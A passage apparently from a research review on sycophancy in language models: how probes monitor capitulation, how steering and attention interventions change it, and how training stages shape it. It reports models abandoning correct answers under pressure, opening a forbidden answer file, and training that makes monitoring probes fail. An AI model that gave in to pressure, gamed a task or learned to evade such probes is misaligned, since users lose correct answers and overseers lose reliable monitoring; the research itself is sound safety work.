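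AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms would be false. Lee's best result was an AUROC of 0.841 for Qwen3-4B with full replies, where the model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers. At that rate, it would abandon 136 of 1,000 correct answers and keep 864. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a monitor using the probe to catch 80% of the abandoned answers would raise 109 correct alarms and about 245 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. A monitor using only the answer's probability, with an AUROC of 0.797, would raise about 320 false alarms to catch the same share, so the probe would avoid about a quarter of them.

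The monitor also has to work on kinds of pressure that its designers didn't use to build it. Lee used a single objection, and Dies and colleagues used three mild expressions of doubt, none of which gave the model a reason to change its answer. A stricter test would fit the monitor to unexplained doubt and then apply it, with the same alarm threshold, to claims of expertise, misleading documents and sustained arguments. Some of those arguments should be sound, because developers can't use the monitor to decide when to intervene if it gives the same warning before a model accepts a valid correction as before it abandons a correct answer.

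## How reliably does steering change persuadability, and what does it cost?

A monitor can detect that a model is about to abandon a correct answer, but preventing it takes an intervention. Most of the steering experiments described so far report averages over many questions, which can hide failures on a large share of them. Suppose a vector meant to make a model stand firm raises the log-odds of its answer under challenge by 3 on 50% of questions, has no effect on 20%, and lowers the log-odds by 1 on 30%. The average rise is 1.2, even though the vector makes the model easier to sway on 30% of questions.

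### When steering moves an answer the wrong way

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted such failures in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, such as seeking power or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each behaviour had its own set of two-option questions, with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. Braun filled in each answer to 250 questions, recorded the activations at layer 13, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. The test on 500 other questions measured:

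effect = (log-odds of the matching answer with steering) − (log-odds without steering)

Steering had a positive effect on average, but in about a third of individual cases it pushed the answer the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

None of the 36 behaviours is sycophancy or capitulation. The closest are openness and a willingness to accept changes to one's own goals, so these figures can't be applied to persuadability. But the failure rate varies so much between behaviours that no particular rate can be assumed for a new vector.

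Braun's work builds on two findings from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues introduced this way of building vectors and tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Subtracting their sycophancy vector slightly improved Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues then showed that such vectors often have the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, partly because models favour certain answer tokens, such as "A" or "Yes". Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly easy to steer in a Qwen model too. Adding new instructions to the prompt weakened the effects. This is a concern for persuadability because every challenge adds new text.

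Braun found two properties of the training data that predict success. Let dᵢ be the difference in activations for question i, and d the steering vector, which is the average of all the dᵢ. The first property is agreement:

agreement = average cosine between dᵢ and d

The other is how well the two kinds of answer separate along d. If μ₊ and μ₋ are their average positions on that line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their spreads:

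separation = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2]

Agreement matters because differences that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel out when averaged. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. Behaviours with higher agreement or better separation had larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

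High agreement between the training differences doesn't guarantee a good vector. Braun also built vectors from six other kinds of prompt, all of which added an instruction, worked examples or both. These additions made the differences agree more, but the vectors were no more reliable. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same added text, which gave the differences something in common whether or not it concerned the behaviour. A vector built by contrasting "stand firm" with "be open-minded" could have high agreement for the same reason.

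*Many Biases, One Circuit* found that steering models to be more confident did not reliably make them less persuadable. If models follow cues because they are unsure, raising their confidence should make them follow cues less. The paper tested this by steering models along a direction that separates questions they answer confidently from questions they don't. In 13 settings across four model families, this changed the models' confidence while keeping their accuracy high. Higher confidence went with less cue-following in seven settings and more in six. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, steering changed confidence by up to 0.41, but the share of answers that followed the cue changed by at most 0.03.

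If the slope had stayed fixed, raising the intercept should have reduced flips. Either the steering also changed how strongly the cue affected the model, or it raised measured confidence without strengthening whatever the cue has to overcome. Developers therefore can't assume that a vector that makes a model more confident in its answers will also make it harder to persuade.

### Dispositions, knowledge and coherence

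Some kinds of behaviour may suit steering better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 100 on their coherence, their relevance to the question and how strongly they showed the behaviour.

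| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. If so, steering may work well on persuadability, which is a disposition. But not all of their results fit this conclusion. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. The ranking in the table therefore may not hold at every strength.

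Steering's advantage over prompting was among the largest for sycophancy, along with power-seeking and hallucination, where the advantage exceeded 60 points. But these experiments made the model more sycophantic, and developers usually want to make it less so. Bas and Novak cite earlier work on prompting which found that models are often easier to move in one direction along a trait than the other, so a vector that readily increases sycophancy may be much less effective at reducing it.

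Separation did not predict success in Bas and Novak's study, where its correlation with the final behaviour score was −0.045. This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured different things. Braun divided the distance between the two groups by their spread and used the result to predict the change that steering caused. Bas and Novak used the distance alone to predict the final score, which also depends on how strongly the model shows the behaviour before steering.

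Steering had large side effects. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was a GPT-4 model. As steering strength increased, the behaviour score rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. At a moderate strength, coherence and relevance should therefore be higher than these averages.

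Lost coherence can also look like rigidity. If strong steering made the model from the start of this report answer more randomly, halving all its log-odds, its slope would fall from 3 to 1.5, as if it had become less persuadable. But its intercept would also fall, from 2 to 1, so its answer would still flip at the same challenge strength of 2/3. A grader that looks only for concessions could also count a rambling reply that never concedes as resistance.

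### Steering moral reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied whether stable reasoning makes a model harder to persuade. They asked models to judge moral scenarios in four written steps. Another model scored how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Kantian ethics, which judges them by duties. The drift rate is the share of the three transitions between steps at which the leading theory changes:

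drift = (number of changes) / 3

Drift averaged 0.55 to 0.58 in the three models Huang and colleagues analysed in full, and only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same leading theory throughout. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they built a steering direction by subtracting the average activation in drifting responses from the average in consistent ones, then used it in two experiments.

In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues added the direction to saved activations from 30 responses, one layer at a time, without having the models generate text. They then used a probe to read which theory the altered activations represented. At the best of the 14 layers tested, estimated drift fell by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. They treat these figures as upper bounds because the altered activations never passed through the rest of the network. The samples were also so small that the reduction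 in Llama amounts to a change at about two transitions.

In the second experiment, they added the direction while the models were writing. The table shows how often the models' judgments matched the benchmark answers in scenarios where the original reasoning had been consistent and in those where it had drifted. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model and strength | Consistent | Drifting | Gap in points |
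|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 62.3% | 61.0% | 1.3 |
| Llama, 4 | 63.0% | 67.1% | −4.1 |
| Llama, 10 | 64.7% | 64.9% | −0.2 |
| Qwen, unsteered | 54.6% | 51.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen, 4 | 64.8% | 61.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen, 5 | 62.2% | 58.3% | 4.0 |

With the same steering method, the gap between consistent and drifting scenarios widened in Qwen but disappeared or reversed in Llama. Accuracy rose in every steered run, by as much as 10 points in Qwen, but steering may not be the reason. The researchers compressed the steered models' weights to 4 bits to save memory, and they had no unsteered run with the same compression.

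They also tested persuasion on 20 scenarios with consistent reasoning and 20 with drifting reasoning. Each model saw its earlier judgment and then one of three appeals. The table shows how often the model reported changing its judgment, even partly.

| Appeal | Consistent | Drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistics about consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Claimed agreement among experts | 95% | 100% |
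| Emotional appeal | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Models were persuaded 1.29 times as often in scenarios where their reasoning drifted as in scenarios where it stayed consistent (p = 0.015). This result doesn't compare steered with unsteered models, so it doesn't show that steering towards consistency makes a model more resistant to persuasion. The difference may arise because consistent reasoning is more common in clear-cut cases, where the model starts out more confident in its judgment.

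The evidence for the difference between the groups is also weaker than the p-value suggests. The test treated the 120 combinations of scenario and appeal as independent, although each scenario appeared three times. The appeal to experts ended with a question about how the model would revise its judgment. That wording presupposes a revision, which may explain why almost every judgment changed.

### Why a less gullible model can become stubborn

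Even a perfectly reliable intervention can have a more basic problem if it also makes the model ignore good evidence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* measured this effect directly by multiplying the model's attention to a user's cue by a factor λ in every layer. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the model can't attend to the cue. Cue-following fell smoothly as λ fell, so λ works much like a dial for persuadability.

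In Gemma-2-2B, the cue "I think the answer is X" had these effects:

| Condition | Picks the suggested answer when it is wrong | Accuracy when the suggestion is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (λ = 1) | 84% | 98% |
| One tenth of the attention (λ = 0.1) | 31% | 67% |
| No influence from the cue | 14% | 57% |

Reducing attention to one tenth of its original level removed 75% of the increase in cue-following caused by a wrong suggestion, but also 76% of the accuracy gain from a correct one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was somewhat more selective, removing 85% and 60% respectively, although that test used only 40 questions of each kind.

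The dial can't be selective by design, because it acts on the cue's position in the text and not on whether the cue is right. To see what follows, let r be the share of suggestions that are correct, G the accuracy gained from a correct suggestion and H the accuracy lost to a wrong one. The overall effect of listening to users is:

net effect = r·G − (1 − r)·H

A control that shrinks G and H by the same proportion shrinks the net effect by that proportion without changing its sign. It therefore loses some of users' help when they help more than they mislead, and when they mislead more, the model would do even better by ignoring them completely. The table illustrates this for G = H = 40 points.

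| Correct suggestions | No control | Gain and harm both cut by 75% | Only harm cut by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +24 points | +6 | +30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| 20% | −24 | −6 | 0 |

A developer who tests only wrong suggestions would see the same improvement in the last two columns. But the model in the third column also accepts fewer correct suggestions. Lee's direction in Qwen3-4B had a similar effect, eliminating flips but also nearly eliminating corrections.

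*Many Biases, One Circuit* tested a more extreme version of the intervention on conversations in which the model gave a correct answer, the user challenged it, and a scripted assistant reply followed before the model answered again. The intervention blocked attention to both the challenge and the scripted reply in six middle layers. Retractions fell from 37% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2B, while blocking six random layers had no effect. Blocking attention to an objection would also keep the model from using a valid correction, but the study reports no matching test in which the user was right.

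*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) proposes a more selective form of attention steering. The model itself classifies parts of the input as user pressure or useful information. The method then suppresses the pressure and amplifies the information within the same prompt, without changing the model's weights or estimating a steering vector. Its selectivity depends on how well the model separates the two, which is difficult when one sentence contains both, as in "You're wrong, the new edition gives a different date." The classification also doesn't establish whether the information is true. Zhu and colleagues found that false explanations often persuaded GPT-4o, so amplifying such explanations could make matters worse.

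### A test protocol

A fair test of steering persuadability would start with questions the model answers correctly and questions it answers wrongly, matched for initial confidence. Researchers would build the steering direction on some of these questions and test it on others, with at least one kind of challenge not used to build it. They would then vary the challenge's content and the answer it supports.

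| Challenge | Supports a wrong answer | Supports the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer should stay the same | Answer should stay the same |
| Suggestion made one, two or four times, without a reason | Little movement | Little movement |
| One, two or four independent sources | Movement in proportion to their reliability | Movement in proportion to their reliability |

Reliable sources are sometimes wrong, so a good control shouldn't remove all movement towards wrong answers. For each question, researchers can fit one slope to the repeated suggestions and another to the sources, with and without steering:

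change in slope = (slope with steering) − (slope without steering)

The change should be negative for repetition and close to zero for evidence. Where the response isn't a straight line, researchers can compare whole curves instead. They should also report the spread of the changes and the share that go the wrong way, because the average alone would hide the failures Braun found. Estimating that share precisely takes a fairly large test. If 33 of 100 questions move the wrong way, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 24% to 42%.

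Steering with random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. For the sceptical personas in Qwen3-32B, a substantial part of the effect did. But matching the length may not be enough. In the confidence experiment in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, random and shuffled directions changed confidence less than the real direction did, but in three of the four settings compared, they changed cue-following at least as much as the real direction per unit of change in confidence. Researchers should therefore also compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's ordinary answers equally.

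Steering also has to work better than prompting. A natural baseline is to tell the model to change its answer only when given a new reason, since steering is meant to provide that selectivity. Even a simple instruction to stay truthful reduced flips in one of the two models that Genadi and colleagues tested. Another baseline is to let the model reason first, which reduced cue-following in Tulu-3-8B from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. The steered and unsteered models should run at the same numerical precision to avoid the problem in the moral-reasoning study.

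Researchers should measure side effects separately at every steering strength, including changes in accuracy when nobody objects, agreement with users who state well-known facts, and the coherence and relevance of full replies. Multiple-choice scores don't measure rambling. Testing should also continue after the steering stops. New evidence quickly erased beliefs that researchers had steered into two 8-billion-parameter models, so a control that works for one reply may have no effect on the next.

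## Do these representations survive further training?

Developers keep training their models, so a probe or steering direction computed on one version may have to work on the next. Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests and responses, usually in a chat format that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded, often for a result a program can check.

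Further training can change how readily a model gives in to a challenge, the mechanism that makes it give in, and the direction in its activations used to measure this. The behaviour is stable if the same challenge moves the model's answers as far as before. The mechanism is stable if the same attention heads or weights produce that movement, and the direction is stable if a vector computed before the further training still measures the same property afterwards. One can change without the others. For example, a model might give in twice as often through the same heads, or an old probe might stop detecting the behaviour even though its frequency hasn't changed.

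### When models learn to give in

Researchers have often blamed preference optimisation for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. In one test, they challenged the models' answers to maths and medical questions with rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations. In another, they measured how often the models sided with a user's stated opinion.

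| Test | Model | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
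| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across three tests, including one of flattery in personal advice, preference optimisation raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning establish most sycophancy. But of the two behaviours in the table, agreement with opinions became more common after pretraining, while giving up correct answers became less common. The pretrained models produced more malformed replies, so their figures are less certain.

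Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions with short replies such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Preference optimisation raised the share of answers the model gave up from 12% to 32%, and reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

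Yang and colleagues found a smaller rise than Blank and colleagues even in log-odds (0.14 compared with 1.24), so their higher starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference. The two studies used different questions, but they also challenged the model in different ways. Preference optimisation may have made this model much more responsive to bare pressure and only slightly more responsive to rebuttals that give reasons.

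Blank and colleagues also traced the increase to the models that wrote the training responses. In about half of OLMo's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this part of the data produced a rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, one quantity explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate:

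ln(rate of the model writing preferred responses ÷ rate of the model writing rejected responses)

The responses looked harmless. Only 4% of the conversations had several turns, and in the few where a user corrected a fact, the model never wrongly gave in. Tulu 3, whose preference data came from a more varied set of models, became slightly less sycophantic at this stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with responses from the same two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference optimisation therefore depends heavily on which differences between responses it rewards.

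### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data with a direction. They computed a difference in means between answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion and answers that disagreed, then scored each training example x:

s(x) = (average activation on x − average activation over all examples) · v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example lies further towards the sycophantic end than the average example. In preference data, both the preferred and rejected responses were scored.

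| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Fine-tuning examples per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Because that stage also uses far more examples, Yang and colleagues infer that it exposes models to the most sycophancy. Pretraining text scored below average, so the scores give no similar reason to suspect it as a source.

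However, counting examples is not very informative about preference optimisation, because that stage trains on the difference between two responses. Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, and Blank and colleagues showed that this sort of difference can matter. High-scoring examples also tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Adding the direction made SmolLM3 and Tulu write much more sycophantic replies but barely affected OLMo, so its scores are least reliable for OLMo, the model on which the two studies disagree.

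### Training a model to resist harmful prompts

Training can also change which influences a model resists. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to human correction). They then put different personas in the prompt and measured the quality of the model's responses on five health and mental-health tests.

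| Persona in the prompt | Ordinary training | With beneficial-trait data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives prohibited mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 and the score of the model with extra training by 0.119. The careful persona raised both scores by about 0.09. The extra training therefore reduced the response to a harmful prompt without reducing the response to a helpful one, and a control for persuadability would need this kind of selectivity. The model with extra training also scored higher on all seven traits in a separate test, including corrigibility, so it doesn't seem to have become generally stubborn.

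A persona is an instruction about how to behave, though, and these tests don't measure how much an argument changes the model's factual answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report no internal measurements, so the model may have learned to recognise harmful requests without changing a general internal setting for responsiveness.

They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a test of broader misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 in the comparison model. But the comparison model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

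### The heads can stay while the behaviour changes

*Many Biases, One Circuit* tested whether fine-tuning creates the attention heads through which hints change answers or changes how the model uses them. It copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for six of these heads into the fine-tuned Tulu-3-8B. This should have reduced hint-following if fine-tuning had built it into those weights, but the model still chose the suggested wrong answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Copying weights can change behaviour in this set-up, since copying the fine-tuned model's first 12 layers into the pretrained model raised hint-following from 21% to 90%.

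The pretrained model's starting rate is low because pretrained models often can't answer questions in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to switch from. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in chat format, the pretrained version never switched to the suggested answer, while the instruction-tuned version switched on 48%. In plain text, which both can read, the rates were 75% for the pretrained version and 58% for the instruction-tuned version. Across six models tested in plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four. Tuning increased cue-following only in OLMo-2-7B, and that increase was not significant when measured on the model's written answers.

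A small amount of ordinary training is enough to bring the behaviour into the chat format. The paper fine-tuned the pretrained Llama on about 200 general assistant examples, none with a misleading hint. The resulting models chose the suggested answer on 86% to 94% of test prompts, compared with 80% for the model trained on all 939,000 examples. Restoring eight of the shared heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips, while restoring random heads reversed at most 3%. However, the lightly trained models also answered fewer questions correctly without a cue (48% to 54%, compared with 73%), so their original answers may have been easier to change.

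Reinforcement learning, the last stage, then increased the effect of cues. The paper compared checkpoints from before and after this stage in 13 tests, covering two training pipelines, several model sizes and different sets of cues. Δp, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the answer it suggests, grew by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points in 12 of the 13 tests. Eleven of these rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose weights changed 45 times less at this stage than those of the 8B model.

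The models' confidence before the cue did not reliably fall, so the change looks more like a steeper slope than a lower intercept, although the paper measured probabilities, not log-odds. Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model this susceptible. Meta's instruction-tuned model starts from the same pretrained Llama as Tulu-3-8B, but cues moved its answers 15 to 16 points less.

The attention swap described earlier suggests that much of this change lies in the attention patterns of six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the suggested letter. Exchanging the two checkpoints' patterns in those layers moved 72% to 73% of the difference in the cue's effect in Tulu-3-8B and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. For two other kinds of cue, it moved 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where the checkpoints measurably differed. The same heads can therefore remain in place while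 changes in earlier layers make them respond more strongly.

The controls make this result credible but not conclusive. The researchers required the chosen layers to have more than twice the effect of any control set outside the identified circuit. In Tulu, some random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, so the test failed. Those sets included layer 17, which contains a head that passes on the chosen answer. The researchers then drew 20 new sets per pipeline that avoided this layer, and every one moved less than 30%. But they found the problem on the same questions they used for the second test, and each pipeline had fewer than 60.

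The study missed 13 of the criteria it set in advance. One test scaled a checkpoint's attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's. This was required to close at least 60% of the difference between the checkpoints in all four cases, but one case reached only 51%. Scaling attention only in the heads that attend to the suggested letter had no useful effect in Tulu and closed 36% to 37% of the difference in OLMo, so monitoring only those heads would miss much of what training changed.

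### Does a direction keep its meaning?

Directions may be less stable than the heads. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Most of the pretrained versions rarely flipped, so the researchers sorted prompts by whether the tuned version had flipped, then computed a direction from each version's activations on those prompts. In four model families, the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold and changes its direction.

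*Many Biases, One Circuit*, from an overlapping team, suggests a reason for caution. If a pretrained model can't answer in the chat format, its activations there may be poor evidence of how it handles cues, so part of the apparent change in direction could come from the format. A low cosine similarity also doesn't show that a direction appeared only after pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. The vectors kept changing throughout pretraining, so a vector can remain useful for steering even as it changes.

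Information can also remain just as readable after further training even though the model uses it differently. Li and colleagues studied this in small networks that had learned to track two hidden variables in a sequence. They then trained the networks on a task whose reward depended on only one variable, and checked what happened to information about the other. Training could erase this information, leave it readable but no longer used in decisions (rerouting), or leave it readable and in use but accounting for less of the variation in activations (rescaling).

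After supervised fine-tuning, probes could still read the part that matters for predicting the next token 98% as well as before, but the network's decisions responded only 15% as strongly to the unrewarded variable. A developer who tested only the probe would think nothing had changed. The information disappeared only after very long training with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

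Reinforcement learning can preserve the model's use of such information if it includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a penalty of strength β, the best solution for answers *a* and *b* satisfies:

new log-odds of *a* over *b* = old log-odds + (reward of *a* − reward of *b*) / β

If both answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the model keeps its earlier preference between them. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a synthetic task in two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Log-odds between equally rewarded answers returned to their original values with the penalty but grew ten- to twentyfold without it. Many recent training recipes omit the penalty.

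Suppose a model represents how reliable a source is, and this affects how easily the source persuades it. If the examples used for fine-tuning never require the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, it might stop using this representation even though a probe can still read it. Developers would therefore need to repeat causal tests such as activation patching after each round of training, as well as checking the probe.

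Whether a representation appears to survive further training can also depend on the probe. Li and colleagues calculated that shrinking a signal to 3% of its size left the accuracy of an ordinary linear fit unchanged (an R² of 0.954). The R² of a common variant that penalises large weights fell to 0.139, which could be mistaken for an almost complete loss of the information. In three pairs of Qwen models, the accuracy of reading belief states differed by at most 0.05 before and after post-training, although the later layers' activations occupied fewer effective dimensions. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the beliefs were about artificial sequences, not contested claims.

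### Training against the reading

A direction faces a harder test when developers use it to shape the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this with the OLMo preference data that Blank and colleagues had studied. They computed a sycophancy direction after supervised fine-tuning and added a penalty during preference optimisation:

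loss = preference loss + λ · average of (g · z)²

Here z is how far the activation extends along the sycophancy direction, g is how strongly the model's preference between two responses depends on z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is small if the model doesn't use the direction to choose between responses, even if the model still represents sycophancy.

The best version kept sycophancy close to the level it had reached after supervised fine-tuning, and retained almost all the gains from preference optimisation on six tests of ability. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering out suspicious examples helped much less, as expected if the cause is spread across the dataset. Adding the direction during training, as Anthropic had tried with persona vectors, helped moderately.

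This is strong evidence that developers can use an internal direction to prevent an unwanted change in behaviour, although the sycophancy test doesn't show whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the original probe still worked after training. The table includes two other behaviours they trained against: opening a forbidden file that contains the answer, and giving harmful replies. The scores are AUROCs, except those for the forbidden file, which are accuracies averaged over the two classes.

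| Behaviour and training method | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, penalty on using the direction | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Forbidden file, probe score lowers the reward | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Forbidden file, training also changes the activations through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful replies, training changes the activations through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

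The original probe failed badly when training could lower its score by directly changing the activations it read. When the score affected only the reward, the probe stayed much more reliable, because training could act only through the model's replies. In a longer run on harmful replies, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones. Refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

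Refitting a probe works when the information has moved to another direction. In image experiments, Fel and colleagues found cases where training erased the information from a layer or left it readable only by a nonlinear probe. Refitting also needs new labelled examples, which may be hard to collect once training has made the behaviour rare.

Even the original sycophancy probe's high score needs careful interpretation. On the preference data, the probe's direction responded to many of the same tokens as random directions, and automated descriptions of what activated it mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. The probe can recognise sycophantic replies after training, but Fel and colleagues did not test whether it predicts how far a new challenge will move the model's answer.
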